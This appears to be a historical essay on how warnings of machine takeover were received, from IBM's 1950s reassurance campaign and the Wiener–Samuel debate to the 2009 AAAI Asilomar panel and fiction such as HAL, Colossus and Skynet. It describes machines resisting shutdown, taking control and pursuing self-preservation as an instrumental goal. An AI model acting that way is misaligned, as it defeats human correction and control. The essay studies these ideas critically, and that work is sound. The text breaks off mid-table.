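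In the summer of 2000 Charles Yood, a doctoral student in history, found boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's corporate archives at Somers, New York. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the material, including a cartoon in which a boss shouts at an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. Yood concluded that the "giant brain" image had forced the business-machine industry into a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to dispel the idea that computers destroyed jobs.

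Early figures on layoffs favored the computer industry. In 1961 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 20 companies that had installed large computers. Of the 2,800 employees affected, nine had lost their jobs, or about 0.3%. Yood thinks this figure understates the computers' effect on jobs, because some firms moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant. A clerk could learn from the figure that she was unlikely to be dismissed, but not whether anyone would replace her when she left.

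The best-known piece of the campaign is the film *Desk Set* (1957). Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who installs a computer in a broadcasting company's reference library, and Katharine Hepburn plays the head librarian, who suspects that he has come to put her staff out of work. The librarians keep their jobs, and the computer, nicknamed Emmy, goes haywire when a technician mistakenly asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu. A hairpin fixes it. IBM partly sponsored the film and supplied the equipment on the set, operators and training, and the credits prominently acknowledge its help.

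Ensmenger calls the film "an unalloyed triumph" for IBM and argues that its involvement only makes sense as part of the wider effort at reassurance. That is a reasonable inference from the company's conduct, though he cites no IBM executive on what the company hoped to gain. Yood uses the same film as evidence of public fear, which is also reasonable, because before the happy ending the computer fires the library staff, the head of the network and the efficiency expert, who isn't on the payroll. Nobody seems to have measured how the film affected audiences. The evidence for its effect is a reviewer who found that automation was "plainly no menace to Kate".

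The film answers the fear about jobs by showing that the machine is stupid, rather than by arguing that clever machines create new work. A computer that one wrong word can confuse will not replace a librarian, and it certainly won't take over the world. The film's answer therefore also dismisses the fear of machine takeover, without anyone having to consider what a cleverer machine might do.

### Did nervous customers stop IBM's AI research?

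Several writers claim that fear of thinking machines made IBM give up research on artificial intelligence, a popular story that has become exaggerated through retelling. In the framework, this would be a ripple effect, with frightening headlines alarming customers and their alarm ending the research.

Rozek (2014), in *As I See It*, a column for users of IBM computers, tells the most dramatic version of the story of IBM's retreat from AI research. In this version, Nathaniel Rochester, chief engineer of the IBM 701, returned from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, with news that machines would soon do any work a man can do. Orders for the 701 then dried up, and IBM suspended its AI research. The dates don't support this account. IBM had announced the 701's successor, the 704, in 1954, which could explain a fall in orders for the older machine without the conference. The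 prediction came from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who published it in 1965.

Pamela McCorduck, who knew most of the field's founders, gives a more careful version in her history *Machines Who Think*, quoted in *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, a column from National Chengchi University in Taiwan. Alex Bernstein, an IBM programmer, was using a 704 to play chess, and stockholders demanded that the company's president, T. J. Watson, explain why it was wasting money on games. Sales executives also feared that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy. IBM therefore ran a hard-sell campaign that portrayed the computer as a "quick moron", able to do only what people told it to do. The column adds that IBM suspended its AI projects and that Arthur Samuel, who wrote its checkers program, left for a competitor in Europe. But in 1964 *Fortune* still described Samuel as a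 consultant to IBM's director of research.

McCorduck returned to the subject in her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019). The "usual story", which she first heard from Samuel, was that T. J. Watson Sr. worried that loose talk of intelligent computers would scare customers away. Samuel worked at IBM and was a good witness to what people there believed. The two accounts may involve different Watsons. The elder Watson died in June 1956, before Bernstein's program had drawn any attention, so the president whom the stockholders challenged must have been his son. Both men may have been wary of the thinking-machine image, or retelling may have merged a remark by the father with a quarrel the son had to deal with.

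In April 1983 Ralph Gomory, IBM's senior vice-president for science and research, denied to McCorduck at a party that the company had a corporate bias against AI. He conceded that IBM had seen little potential in programs that reason with symbols until a few years earlier, but pointed to its work on robotics and speech recognition. She remembered full-page advertisements from about 1981 assuring the public that computers were only big dumb machines that could never think. In the end she accepted his point, writing that IBM had taken AI very seriously "despite years of advertising to the contrary".

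The best evidence that IBM changed its policy on AI is in the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing. It reports that IBM's interest in AI "cooled" after the early work of Rochester and others, and that an internal report of about 1960 took a strong position against broad support for the field. Work on checkers and chess continued. The book gives no reason for the cooling, and it draws mostly on published accounts and interviews, with little from company or personal papers. *AI at IBM Research* (2000), by the IBM researchers Apte, Morgenstern and Hong, provides some support. It describes the company as active in AI since the 1950s, but says that IBM formed an AI group only in the early 1980s, after which the research became especially active.

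IBM told the public that computers could not think, and for about two decades it did not back AI broadly, but the evidence linking the two is much weaker. Gomory's concession suggests another explanation, that the company's scientists thought the research unpromising. One of them, the mathematician Alan Hoffman, interrupted McCorduck's conversation with Gomory to complain that expert systems, the AI programs then in fashion, had achieved nothing. People like him would have written an internal report against AI even if no customer had been afraid. The text of the 1960 report, or the sales department's memoranda from those years, might settle the question. Until a historian produces them, the claim that customer unease cooled IBM's research rests mainly on what Samuel and others told McCorduck.

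### Inside one article: *Fortune*, October 1964

A single text makes the general argument about attenuation easier to judge. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) was a long feature in *Fortune*, whose readers were the executives who bought computers. Some of the signals that reached Burck are still in print, so a reader can compare them with what he wrote.

Burck begins with the fears that computers will cause intolerable unemployment, that they will become so intelligent that they relegate most people to "a humiliating and intolerably inferior role", and that people will hand over important decisions, including moral ones, because a machine's answers look so neat. He dismisses the fear about jobs in a paragraph, refers readers to an earlier article in the series, and attributes the belief to "offbeat groups" such as the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution. The signatories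 of the committee's March 1964 letter to President Johnson included the chemist Linus Pauling, who had two Nobel prizes.

Burck never mentioned Wiener or his 1960 warning about machines that people cannot easily stop, although he relied heavily on Samuel, who had replied to the warning in *Science* that year. Part of the idea appears in Burck's discussion of the fear about decisions, where two Seattle academics, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, worry that military computers will react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. Burck answers that experts are already studying the problem.

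Burck then decodes the question of whether computers could outwit people as a question about whether anyone can make a computer behave like a human being. Much of the article shows how hard that is. Burck says that computers write dreadful verse and tedious music, and that a program to write like Shakespeare might need more talent than Shakespeare had. This is fair evidence that computers are bad at imitating people, but a machine could be dangerous without being anything like a person. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck quotes, made almost exactly that objection. Neisser said that if machines thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people, and he was worried because they don't.

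The article relies on Samuel as its authority. Burck places him "close to center" in the field, between "conservative extremists" who think that machines will never form concepts and "optimistic extremists" such as Simon and Marvin Minsky of MIT. Samuel expected programs that change their own rules, and programs that instruct one machine to design and build a more powerful one. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, published a year later, has much the same starting point. But Samuel held that people would first have to show a machine how to do these things, which would require them to understand still more than the machine, and that man would therefore "necessarily be on top".

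Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of its makers. He guessed that the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. His guess applied only to copying the brain when nobody knew its wiring, not to capable machines of every kind, and he added that the odds would improve as people came to understand thinking. But the comparison is so vivid that a reader could easily remember it as the answer to the question in the title.

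The article then supports the odds with a cost estimate. Burck reports that a copy of the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each brain cell and 1 cent for each connection. But his own figures, about 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, give $500 million for the cells and $10 billion for the connections. That total of $10.5 billion is less than half of what the United States spent on the Apollo moon programme. The printed total is about 100 million times too high, and would be right only if every cell connected to every other cell. Burck credited it to unnamed "others", so he may have repeated someone else's mistake. Nobody could have built a brain for $10.5 billion either, because nobody had a plan for one, but the absurd price made the idea look more ridiculous than the evidence did.

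Burck's opening paragraph mentions the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids in "the bombastic pages of today's science-fiction magazines". Wiener had used the sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate how a machine can carry out a command too faithfully, but Burck uses it to show that the fear is ancient. This framing also invites readers to think about the people who are afraid instead of the machine, though an old fear may still be sound.

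At the end, Burck calls Johnson and Kobler's case one-sided because it rests on "supposition and extrapolation" and not on experience, though he grants that only fools would ignore it. He then argues that the existence of the warnings is evidence that people are unlikely to overlook them. This is sometimes true, and the military studies he mentions may be an example, but it isn't true in general. When scientists and officials warned New Jersey householders about radon, the most common response was apathy. The argument also undermines itself, because readers who believe a warning will be heeded once somebody has given it have less reason to heed it themselves.

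Burck had a better argument from competition. A company that let a machine make its decisions would lose ground to smarter rivals, so competition would discourage carelessness. That holds as long as managers judge better than machines. If machines became the better judges, companies whose managers refused to hand over decisions would lose ground instead. Early in the article, he had noticed that the fear about decisions would become academic if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, but he didn't apply the point to his own argument.

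This *Fortune* article gave more attention to the warning that machines might outwit people, but weakened its content. The possibility got a headline and many pages, more space than most business magazines gave it. The article covered Neisser's objection and Johnson and Kobler's warning at some length, but it left out Wiener's argument and presented the idea of an independent machine alongside a heart-attack joke and a sum that was wrong by eight orders of magnitude.

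Burck was right that the computers of 1964 were nowhere near outwitting anyone. But the reason he took from Samuel, that people must always understand more than the machines they build, has held up less well. Samuel's own program already beat him at checkers, which he attributed to its memory and speed. Much later, AlphaZero, a program from the London company DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. McCorduck notes that it started with only the rules. Its makers did not need to understand those games better than it did. This disproves Samuel's claim, at least for board games, but doesn't show that such machines will escape control.

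### What the public thought

By 1970 a journalist could treat reassurance about computers as the accepted opinion. In a *Life* article about a robot called Shaky, Darrach (1970) claimed that its computer showed machines can think, contrary to "the soothing conventional view" of the computer as a glorified abacus. He presumably exaggerated how widely that view was held to make his story bolder. Opinion surveys show more mixed views.

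The earliest of them was a national survey of about 3,000 American adults, which Robert Lee carried out in 1963 and published in 1970. He found that people's beliefs about computers fell along two dimensions: the computer as a beneficial tool of mankind, and the computer as a strange and awesome thinking machine that might outdo people. The two were largely independent, so someone who welcomed what computers did for science or business could also find them frightening. The industry's advertisements showing how useful computers were could therefore raise a person's score on the first dimension without changing the second. The "quick moron" line addressed the second dimension more directly by denying that the machine could think, but Lee had no earlier survey to compare with his own, so he could not show whether it had worked.

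In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies, an umbrella body for computing professionals, and *Time* magazine surveyed about 1,000 adults. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reported some of the results and repeated several of the questions about four years later with 300 adults and 543 young people. In 1971, 54% agreed that computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed. In the later survey, 37% of adults agreed and 50% disagreed. About 92% in both surveys thought that nobody could escape the influence of computers.

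A fall of 17 points is too large to be sampling error alone. Part of the change may still come from differences in who answered, since *Creative Computing* was a magazine for computer enthusiasts and may not have reached the same kind of people as a national poll. The later survey also asked about jobs and privacy.

| Statement in the *Creative Computing* survey | Adults who agreed | Young people who agreed |
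|---|---|---|
| A person today cannot escape the influence of computers | 91.6% | 66.6% |
| Computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe | 72.6% | 61.3% |
| Computers will create as many jobs as they eliminate | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| It is possible to design systems that protect the privacy of data | 60.2% | 48.6% |
| Computers dehumanize society | 37.4% | 39.9% |

The commentary beside the table in Creative Computing gives 70% for adults on the question about jobs, but the table gives 62.5%. If the table is right, most adults accepted what the industry had been telling them, that computers were tools and that people would still have jobs. Young people were more doubtful on both points, although they had grown up with the same reassurance. No item asked whether computers might act against their operators' wishes, so the survey can't show whether that fear had faded.

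An Australian survey published in 1983 revisited Lee's two dimensions and found different attitudes. Its respondents were very concerned that computers would take jobs and dehumanize people, and uneasy about the control computers could have over their lives. Australia was in recession, with unemployment at around 10%, which alone gave people reason to worry about labour-saving machines. A comparison with Americans in 1963 therefore cannot separate the effects of country, economy and twenty more years of experience with computers.

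The dates don't support the idea that reassurance simply moved the public's fear from thinking machines to jobs and privacy. People worried about both jobs and thinking machines from the start. *Collier's* was asking about jobs in the early 1950s, before most of the reassurance campaign, and the industry defended itself on employment from then on. Concern about privacy more plausibly arose later, but the obvious cause is the spread of data banks that held people's credit records, which worried people without any prompting from advertisers.

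Disappointing experience with computers may have reduced people's awe of them more than any campaign by IBM or others did. Ensmenger describes how the business press became critical of computers in the late 1960s. In 1968 a survey found that only half of corporate users were convinced that their computers had paid off, and McKinsey reported that most companies' computer projects were in trouble. *Fortune*, which had once predicted offices without the human element, reported in 1969 that businesses were "waking up to the fact that they were oversold".

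## AI researchers and their institutions, 1960 to 2014

Scientists heard the warning about intelligent machines before the executives who got it at second or third hand from Burck in *Fortune*. Kasperson and colleagues list scientists first among their stations, and scientists could weigh the argument itself before journalists, companies and officials could change it. Norbert Wiener published a warning in *Science* in May 1960, and Arthur Samuel of IBM published a refutation there in September.

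### Wiener's warning

Wiener taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines could already go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this made them both effective and dangerous. He said the man in the street believed that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People inferred from this that a machine must always remain subject to its maker, who could interfere with it at any moment, but Wiener thought the inference was false.

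Wiener thought part of the danger was speed. He granted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but they might need much longer to understand it than it took to act, and criticism would be useless once it had acted. An off switch does not solve this, because somebody has to know in time that the machine needs switching off. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his limbs.

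The rest of the danger lay in the instructions. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine would have to learn to fight a nuclear war from war games, since nobody has experience of a real one. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while destroying the country.

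Wiener's example of a machine that outdid its designer was Samuel's checkers program. The program recorded past games and used them to adjust the weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply was therefore partly a dispute about his own work. The passages collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* contain this chain of argument:

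1. A machine has no will.
2. Nothing comes out of it that nobody put in, except when it malfunctions, which is infrequent.
3. The intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.
4. It cannot do anything cleverer until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
5. Anyone who disagrees believes either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

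Samuel was right that machines had no will, if "will" means a source of purposes that nobody supplied, but the bottle factory goes wrong without one. Wiener had made a similar point in 1952, writing that the dangers of the machine were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not of an independent will. Samuel (1981) quoted that passage with approval two decades after their exchange.

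Samuel's point does count against Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves. Wiener argued that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient but cannot fully have both, since many clever Greek slaves must have dominated less intelligent Roman masters. But those slaves had wants of their own before anyone bought them, and Wiener gave no reason why a machine would acquire any by becoming more intelligent. Later writers, including the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008, argued that a capable machine with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both help it to reach the goal. In Samuel's terms, these would be subsidiary intentions, which a programmer may not have approved even after approving the goal and the rules for pursuing it.

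The claim that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody put it in is true in the sense that the program and its data determine the result. But the programmer may not know the result, just as Euclid did not know every theorem that follows from his axioms. Samuel's argument that people stay in control depends on the programmer knowing the result, because an operator cannot prevent an outcome he does not foresee.

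Samuel's exception for malfunctions was also too narrow. Less than three weeks after his reply appeared, a new American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The radar was working as built, but its designers had not allowed for signals bouncing off the rising moon. What happened next supports Samuel, though, because the officers on duty doubted the report and nobody launched anything.

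Samuel was also right that somebody has to tell a machine how to proceed, but he had told his program how to learn from its games, not how to beat him. Wiener overstated the result when he concluded that such programs escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel had chosen the factors that the program could weigh, and he could turn it off whenever he liked. A machine can be unpredictable without being hard to stop. It becomes hard to stop when it acts faster than people can follow, which a checkers program does not do.

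The choice between magic and mechanism is a problem only for someone who believes that the human will lies outside nature, and it would not have troubled Wiener. As the historian Hong (2004) explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, there was no essential difference in Wiener's cybernetics between a person's intentional movement and a torpedo following its target. He could accept that people are mechanical in Samuel's sense and still think they have purposes.

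Samuel answered part of Wiener's claim and replaced another part with a weaker one. He insisted that a machine is not a genie. Wiener had mentioned the genie of the *Arabian Nights* among several tales in which magic grants requests literally. A reader who saw only Samuel's reply would have thought that Wiener credited computers with supernatural powers.

The reply was reasonable as a judgement on the computers of 1960, since no machine then in use could have resisted its operators. Samuel worked for IBM from 1949 to 1966, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, and the company wanted customers to think of computers as obedient. But he held the same view in 1981, fifteen years after he left. In a draft review for the editor of Wiener's papers, he accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified.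 The same draft describes huge gains in the speed and complexity of computers, which Samuel thought would have frightened Wiener more. These gains did not change Samuel's own opinion, because his argument rested on what a machine is, and no increase in capability could count against it.

### How the dispute reached the public

After his wartime work, Wiener decided to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new machines, as quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017). According to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter sceptical of technological alarm, an editor at the *New York Times* asked him in 1949 for an article on the machine age, turned down two drafts, and then asked for another copy of the first so that he could combine them. Wiener thought this impractical and gave up, so the newspaper's readers in 1949 did not see his prediction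 that machines would do what people ask and not what they ought to ask.

Newspapers sometimes reported Wiener's views in a cruder form. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". Wiener had not called machines evil, and his argument is strongest for machines with no motives. In 1961 the humorist Felicia Lamport published a poem, which Hong quotes, about thinking machines that scientists fear will "make mincemeat of Wieners".

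In February 1964, *U.S. News & World Report* published a long interview with Norbert Wiener, "Machines Smarter Than Men?", which asked him whether computers might one day get the upper hand. He answered that there was definitely such a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude, and that its source was intellectual laziness. He did not expect machines to learn more than people for a long time, if ever. He said that robots taking over the earth was science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to the machine. On nuclear war, he repeated his 1960 warning that a computer could win "technically" and destroy everything.

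The magazine also interviewed Robert Fano, who directed Project MAC, MIT's large computing project. He compared a computer to a knife, which is dangerous in the hands of an irresponsible person. By this time he and Wiener agreed that people were responsible for what computers did, but they worried about different people. Fano's comparison covers careless or malicious users, while Wiener thought that even a conscientious general could destroy his own country by giving a computer a definition of victory that looked sensible.

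Wiener died the following month. *God and Golem, Inc.*, his book on the same themes, came out that year, and Hong records that it was widely read and reviewed. The public could therefore read the warning in Wiener's own words as well as in the headlines, so it is hard to argue that anybody suppressed it.

### Armer's review and Good's speculation

AI researchers in the early 1960s complained that people denied machines could be intelligent. Paul Armer, a computing manager at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, wanted a better climate for research. His review *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* examined the reasons people gave for this denial, including the argument that a computer does only what its programmer tells it. He proposed treating intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions, on which people and machines both have a place.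 Many students of AI read the review in *Computers and Thought*, the 1963 collection edited by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman.

Armer disputed one of the main claims behind Samuel's reassurance but did not draw Wiener's conclusion. A warning about takeover has two parts, that machines could become very capable and that people might then fail to control them. Armer strengthened the case for the first part but did not address the second. His colleagues had an obvious reason to do the same, since they had to persuade sponsors that their machines would work.

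I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, warned of machine takeover in 1965, but the warning was a small part of his paper. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in a technical annual, begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of it discusses how to do so with artificial networks of nerve cells. The only warning is the condition that the machine be docile, and Good did not explain how to make it so. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

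A computer scientist who ignored Good's paper could have had sound reasons. Good could not say how to build the first machine in the series, and his date was wrong. A search of the reviews and citations of the time would be needed to find out how many readers rejected the argument and how many never noticed it. Unlike Wiener's article, the paper does not seem to have provoked a published refutation.

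Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace Good's argument to Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005, who called the idea the technological singularity. Vinge was a mathematician better known for his novels, and Kurzweil was an inventor whose forecasts were mostly enthusiastic. Good had been a wartime colleague of Turing, but AI researchers of the 2000s met his argument through Vinge and Kurzweil, and many judged it by these newer advocates.

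### No agency to tell

Kasperson and colleagues' list of stations includes the institution that manages a risk and the public agency, but neither existed for machine takeover. In 1960 the United States had an Atomic Energy Commission for reactors and a Food and Drug Administration for medicines, but no office was responsible for keeping intelligent machines under control. A New Jersey householder who phoned about radon reached someone whose job was to answer. Samuel had no such duty when he answered Wiener. Insurers did not fill the gap either, because they set premiums from records of past losses, and machine takeover had caused none.

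The government bodies that dealt with AI were funding it. Hong describes how the US Navy funded the Perceptron, an early learning machine modelled on networks of nerve cells, and the Defense Department's research agency supported Project MAC. When officials reviewed the field, they asked whether it worked. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and British funding shrank. His report made takeover look remote, although the council had not asked him about control.

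Warnings that computers would cause unemployment, by contrast, did reach people with a duty to respond, since jobs were the concern of labour departments, unions and every member of Congress with a factory in the district. Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* counted more than 500 newspapers and magazines that discussed the Triple Revolution statement on automation and unemployment in about a year. In 1963 Harold Seidman of the US Bureau of the Budget had already warned that many government employees faced "a mad, increasingly competitive scramble" for fewer jobs, in a speech quoted in The New York Review of Books. Congress set up a national commission on automation in 1964.

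Nuclear weapons also had officials responsible for them. Hong shows that fear of an accidental war was widespread. Residents of Pomona, California, wondered whether their automatic garage doors might launch missiles, because test launches nearby made the doors fly open. President Kennedy told the United Nations in 1961 that war could come by "accident or miscalculation or by madness", and in 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Wiener's war-game example belonged to this debate, so there were officials who could act on the part of his warning that concerned weapons. No officials had a similar responsibility for his general point about machines and their purposes.

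In his preface to the book by Beard and colleagues, Martin Rees argues that politicians prepare for floods and terrorist attacks, which may happen soon and on their own territory, but have little incentive to address global threats that are unlikely to arise before they leave office. This could plausibly explain why nobody created an agency for such dangers, but an agency would not necessarily have raised concern. The EPA had full responsibility for ethylene dibromide and still narrowed the warning. An agency inspecting intelligent machines in 1965 would have found none, and might well have regularly reassured the public.

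When no station exists to receive a warning, nobody has to record it, reply to it or look at it again when the machines improve. This differs from attenuation, in which a station receives a signal and weakens it. Scientists who doubted Wiener's warning in 1960 had no occasion to reconsider it in 1985. By the early 2000s a private charity, the Singularity Institute, existed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, but AI researchers were free to ignore it, and most did.

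### The Asilomar panel

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society, was the first body of AI researchers to take up the question formally. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, commissioned the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, counting the chairs. They included Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford; Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; and Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of mind. None of those listed were from the Singularity Institute.

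In its notice, AAAI asked panel members to consider the prospect of machines that surpass human intelligence, and it promised on its own page that they would address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxieties. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that the panel had three groups, which covered near-term concerns, speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical problems. The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed in 1975 on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. Selman later said that the panel's meeting was modeled on the 1975 one.

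Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The long-term group suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also favoured more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a more precise definition of an intelligence explosion.

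The researchers had discussed superhuman machines and mostly did not fear them, but a newspaper headline and a blog post gave readers other impressions. John Markoff's July article in the *New York Times* was headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), a blog post that quotes the article, concludes that the scientists had not considered superhuman machines and had kept to nearer problems, such as criminals' use of AI. IJCAI (2009), the programme of an international AI conference in Pasadena, shows that six members of the panel had presented its deliberations to other researchers for an hour ten days before the blog post.

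By the signal test, the panel attenuated the warning, since it received a claim about possible catastrophe and passed on the message that catastrophe was unlikely. It is harder to judge whether it did so fairly. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman gives two reasons for the mood at Asilomar. Members thought the field needed careful study but saw no great urgency. They also noticed that the warnings came from outside AI, and found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

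The panel's lack of urgency was defensible on the evidence in 2009, when computers still struggled to recognize ordinary objects in photographs. Selman reports that about five years later many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. This counts in the panel's favour, because its members' confidence depended on what machines could do and fell when that changed, whereas Samuel's confidence did not depend on it. The objection to outsiders is weaker because it concerns who was speaking. Outsiders may misunderstand a field, but specialists have careers and grants that depend on its good name.

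The advice to reassure the public went further than the evidence. "Low likelihood" had no number attached, and in later surveys the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, which a person could consider unlikely and still want to prevent. The biologists of 1975 had also been unsure about the danger, and they responded with provisional containment rules, which the National Institutes of Health, a US government agency, made a condition of its grants the following year. AAAI had no grants to withhold, and nobody at Asilomar in 2009 could name an experiment that needed containing.

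The panel's discussion of the idea had later effects. In 2012 *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection on the intelligence explosion, reprinted the chairs' report, still in its interim version, beside work by people who took the danger more seriously. A comment printed with *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012) argued that "no one need cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would join the discussion. Horvitz traces the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which he helped to set up at Stanford in 2014, to the panel. Its organizers planned to assess AI and its effects every few years for a century, which would give a group of researchers a standing duty to return to the question but no power to make anyone act on their findings.

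## Whether fiction made machine takeover harder to take seriously

The Asilomar panel of 2009 treated fear of machine takeover as coming from outside science. Horvitz and Selman's report described it as a worry among the lay public that science fiction had popularized for decades, and grouped science-fiction writers with futurists as people who dwell on radical outcomes. The scientists Turing, Wiener and Good had all expressed the same worry.

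The journalist Kelsey Piper, who takes the danger seriously, said on a podcast in March 2021 that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk because they lead people to think the subject is ridiculous. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, quotes her and disagrees, arguing that the danger does resemble the films and that denying this is dishonest and probably makes matters worse.

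Novelists, playwrights and film studios fit the definition of a station, but Kasperson and colleagues did not include them in their list. Neri's *Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applied the framework to AI and included sections on the first fictional robots and on HAL, the computer in the film *2001*.

The complaint that fiction trivialized the warning has four premises:

1. Most people met the idea of machine takeover in stories before they met it anywhere else.
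2. The stories attached symbols to it, such as humanoid bodies, malice, a human hero who wins, and jokes.
3. People therefore came to think of takeover as a kind of entertainment.
4. When a scientist later gave a sober warning, they discounted it because it sounded like the stories.

A person can know an idea from films and still take it seriously, as most people do with nuclear war. The argument therefore needs the fourth premise, even if the other three are well supported.

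### What the stories did to the warning

Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines would come to rule people by evolving faster. In the play *R.U.R.* (1920), the Czech writer Karel Čapek presented machine takeover as a slave revolt. His "robots", a word derived from the Czech for forced labour, are artificial workers of flesh who look like people. After a scientist makes some of them more human, they rebel and kill everyone except one builder. A revolt is easier to stage than an argument about evolution, and it gives the machines a motive, which Butler's argument did not need. The play still presented the danger as serious, because humanity loses.

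Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist and novelist, grew tired of plots in which robots turn on their makers. He attributed the fear behind them to what he called the "Frankenstein complex", an irrational dread that a creation will destroy its creator. In 1942 he published the Three Laws of Robotics, which engineers build into the robots in his stories. A robot may not harm a person or let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that breaks the first law, and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Asimov compared such safeguards to the hilt on a knife.

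The laws implied that engineers would routinely solve the problem of control, and the word "complex" made a warning look like a symptom of a psychological problem in the person who gave it, much as Burck later did in *Fortune*. Asimov himself was less complacent, since many of his plots depend on the laws having results nobody wanted. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the computers that manage the world economy quietly strip their opponents of influence, reasoning that harm to the machines would harm humanity. This is a machine takeover, because people can no longer correct the computers, and Asimov's heroine welcomes it.

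In a survey titled *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, Ascher (1962) found that machine takeover was no longer a major theme in stories about computers, partly because Asimov's laws had strengthened the idea of the robot as a "nonrebelling servant". She suspected that the public still feared domination by machines more than the writers did. She cites a local newspaper editorial that raised this fear and then reassured readers that "one can always pull out the plug".

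Several stories in Ascher's survey contained a version of Wiener's warning about instructions. In one, a railway falls into confusion because someone left a minor detail out of its train-scheduling program. In another, a computer that runs a city's routine services obstructs the return of people who fled a war three years earlier. In a third, computers can change their goals and pursue them by indirect means, and their maker realizes too late that he should have given them the goal of benevolence. Probably few people read these stories. The one Ascher thought had reached the most readers, published in the *Saturday Evening Post*, was about a woman trying to return a mistaken tax refund of $86.16.

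Stanley Kubrick took advice on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) from Marvin Minsky and from Good, who had recently published his speculation about ultraintelligent machines. The film's HAL 9000, the best-known fictional computer of the decade, has no body apart from the spaceship, only a calm voice and camera lenses. The plot dramatizes Wiener's point about the off switch. HAL turns against the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it, which it believes would endanger the mission, and one astronaut survives to switch it off.

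*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) comes closer still. American engineers seal a computer inside a mountain and give it control of the country's nuclear missiles so that human weakness cannot start a war. The computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, fires missiles when the two governments cut the link, and takes charge of the world to keep the peace, on terms its makers would never have accepted. Nobody defeats it. The film drew a far smaller audience than *2001*.

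In *The Terminator* (1984), a defense network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity and sends a cyborg back in time to kill the mother of a resistance leader. Most people remember the cyborg, but a character also explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the 1991 sequel, Skynet fights back after its operators panic and try to pull the plug. skluug points out that Skynet's motive is self-preservation, not hatred. Omohundro later attributed the same motive to capable machines with almost any goal.

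| Work | Humanoid bodies | Malice | Human victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Yes | Partly, as revenge | No |
| Asimov's robot stories | Mostly | No | Hardly needed |
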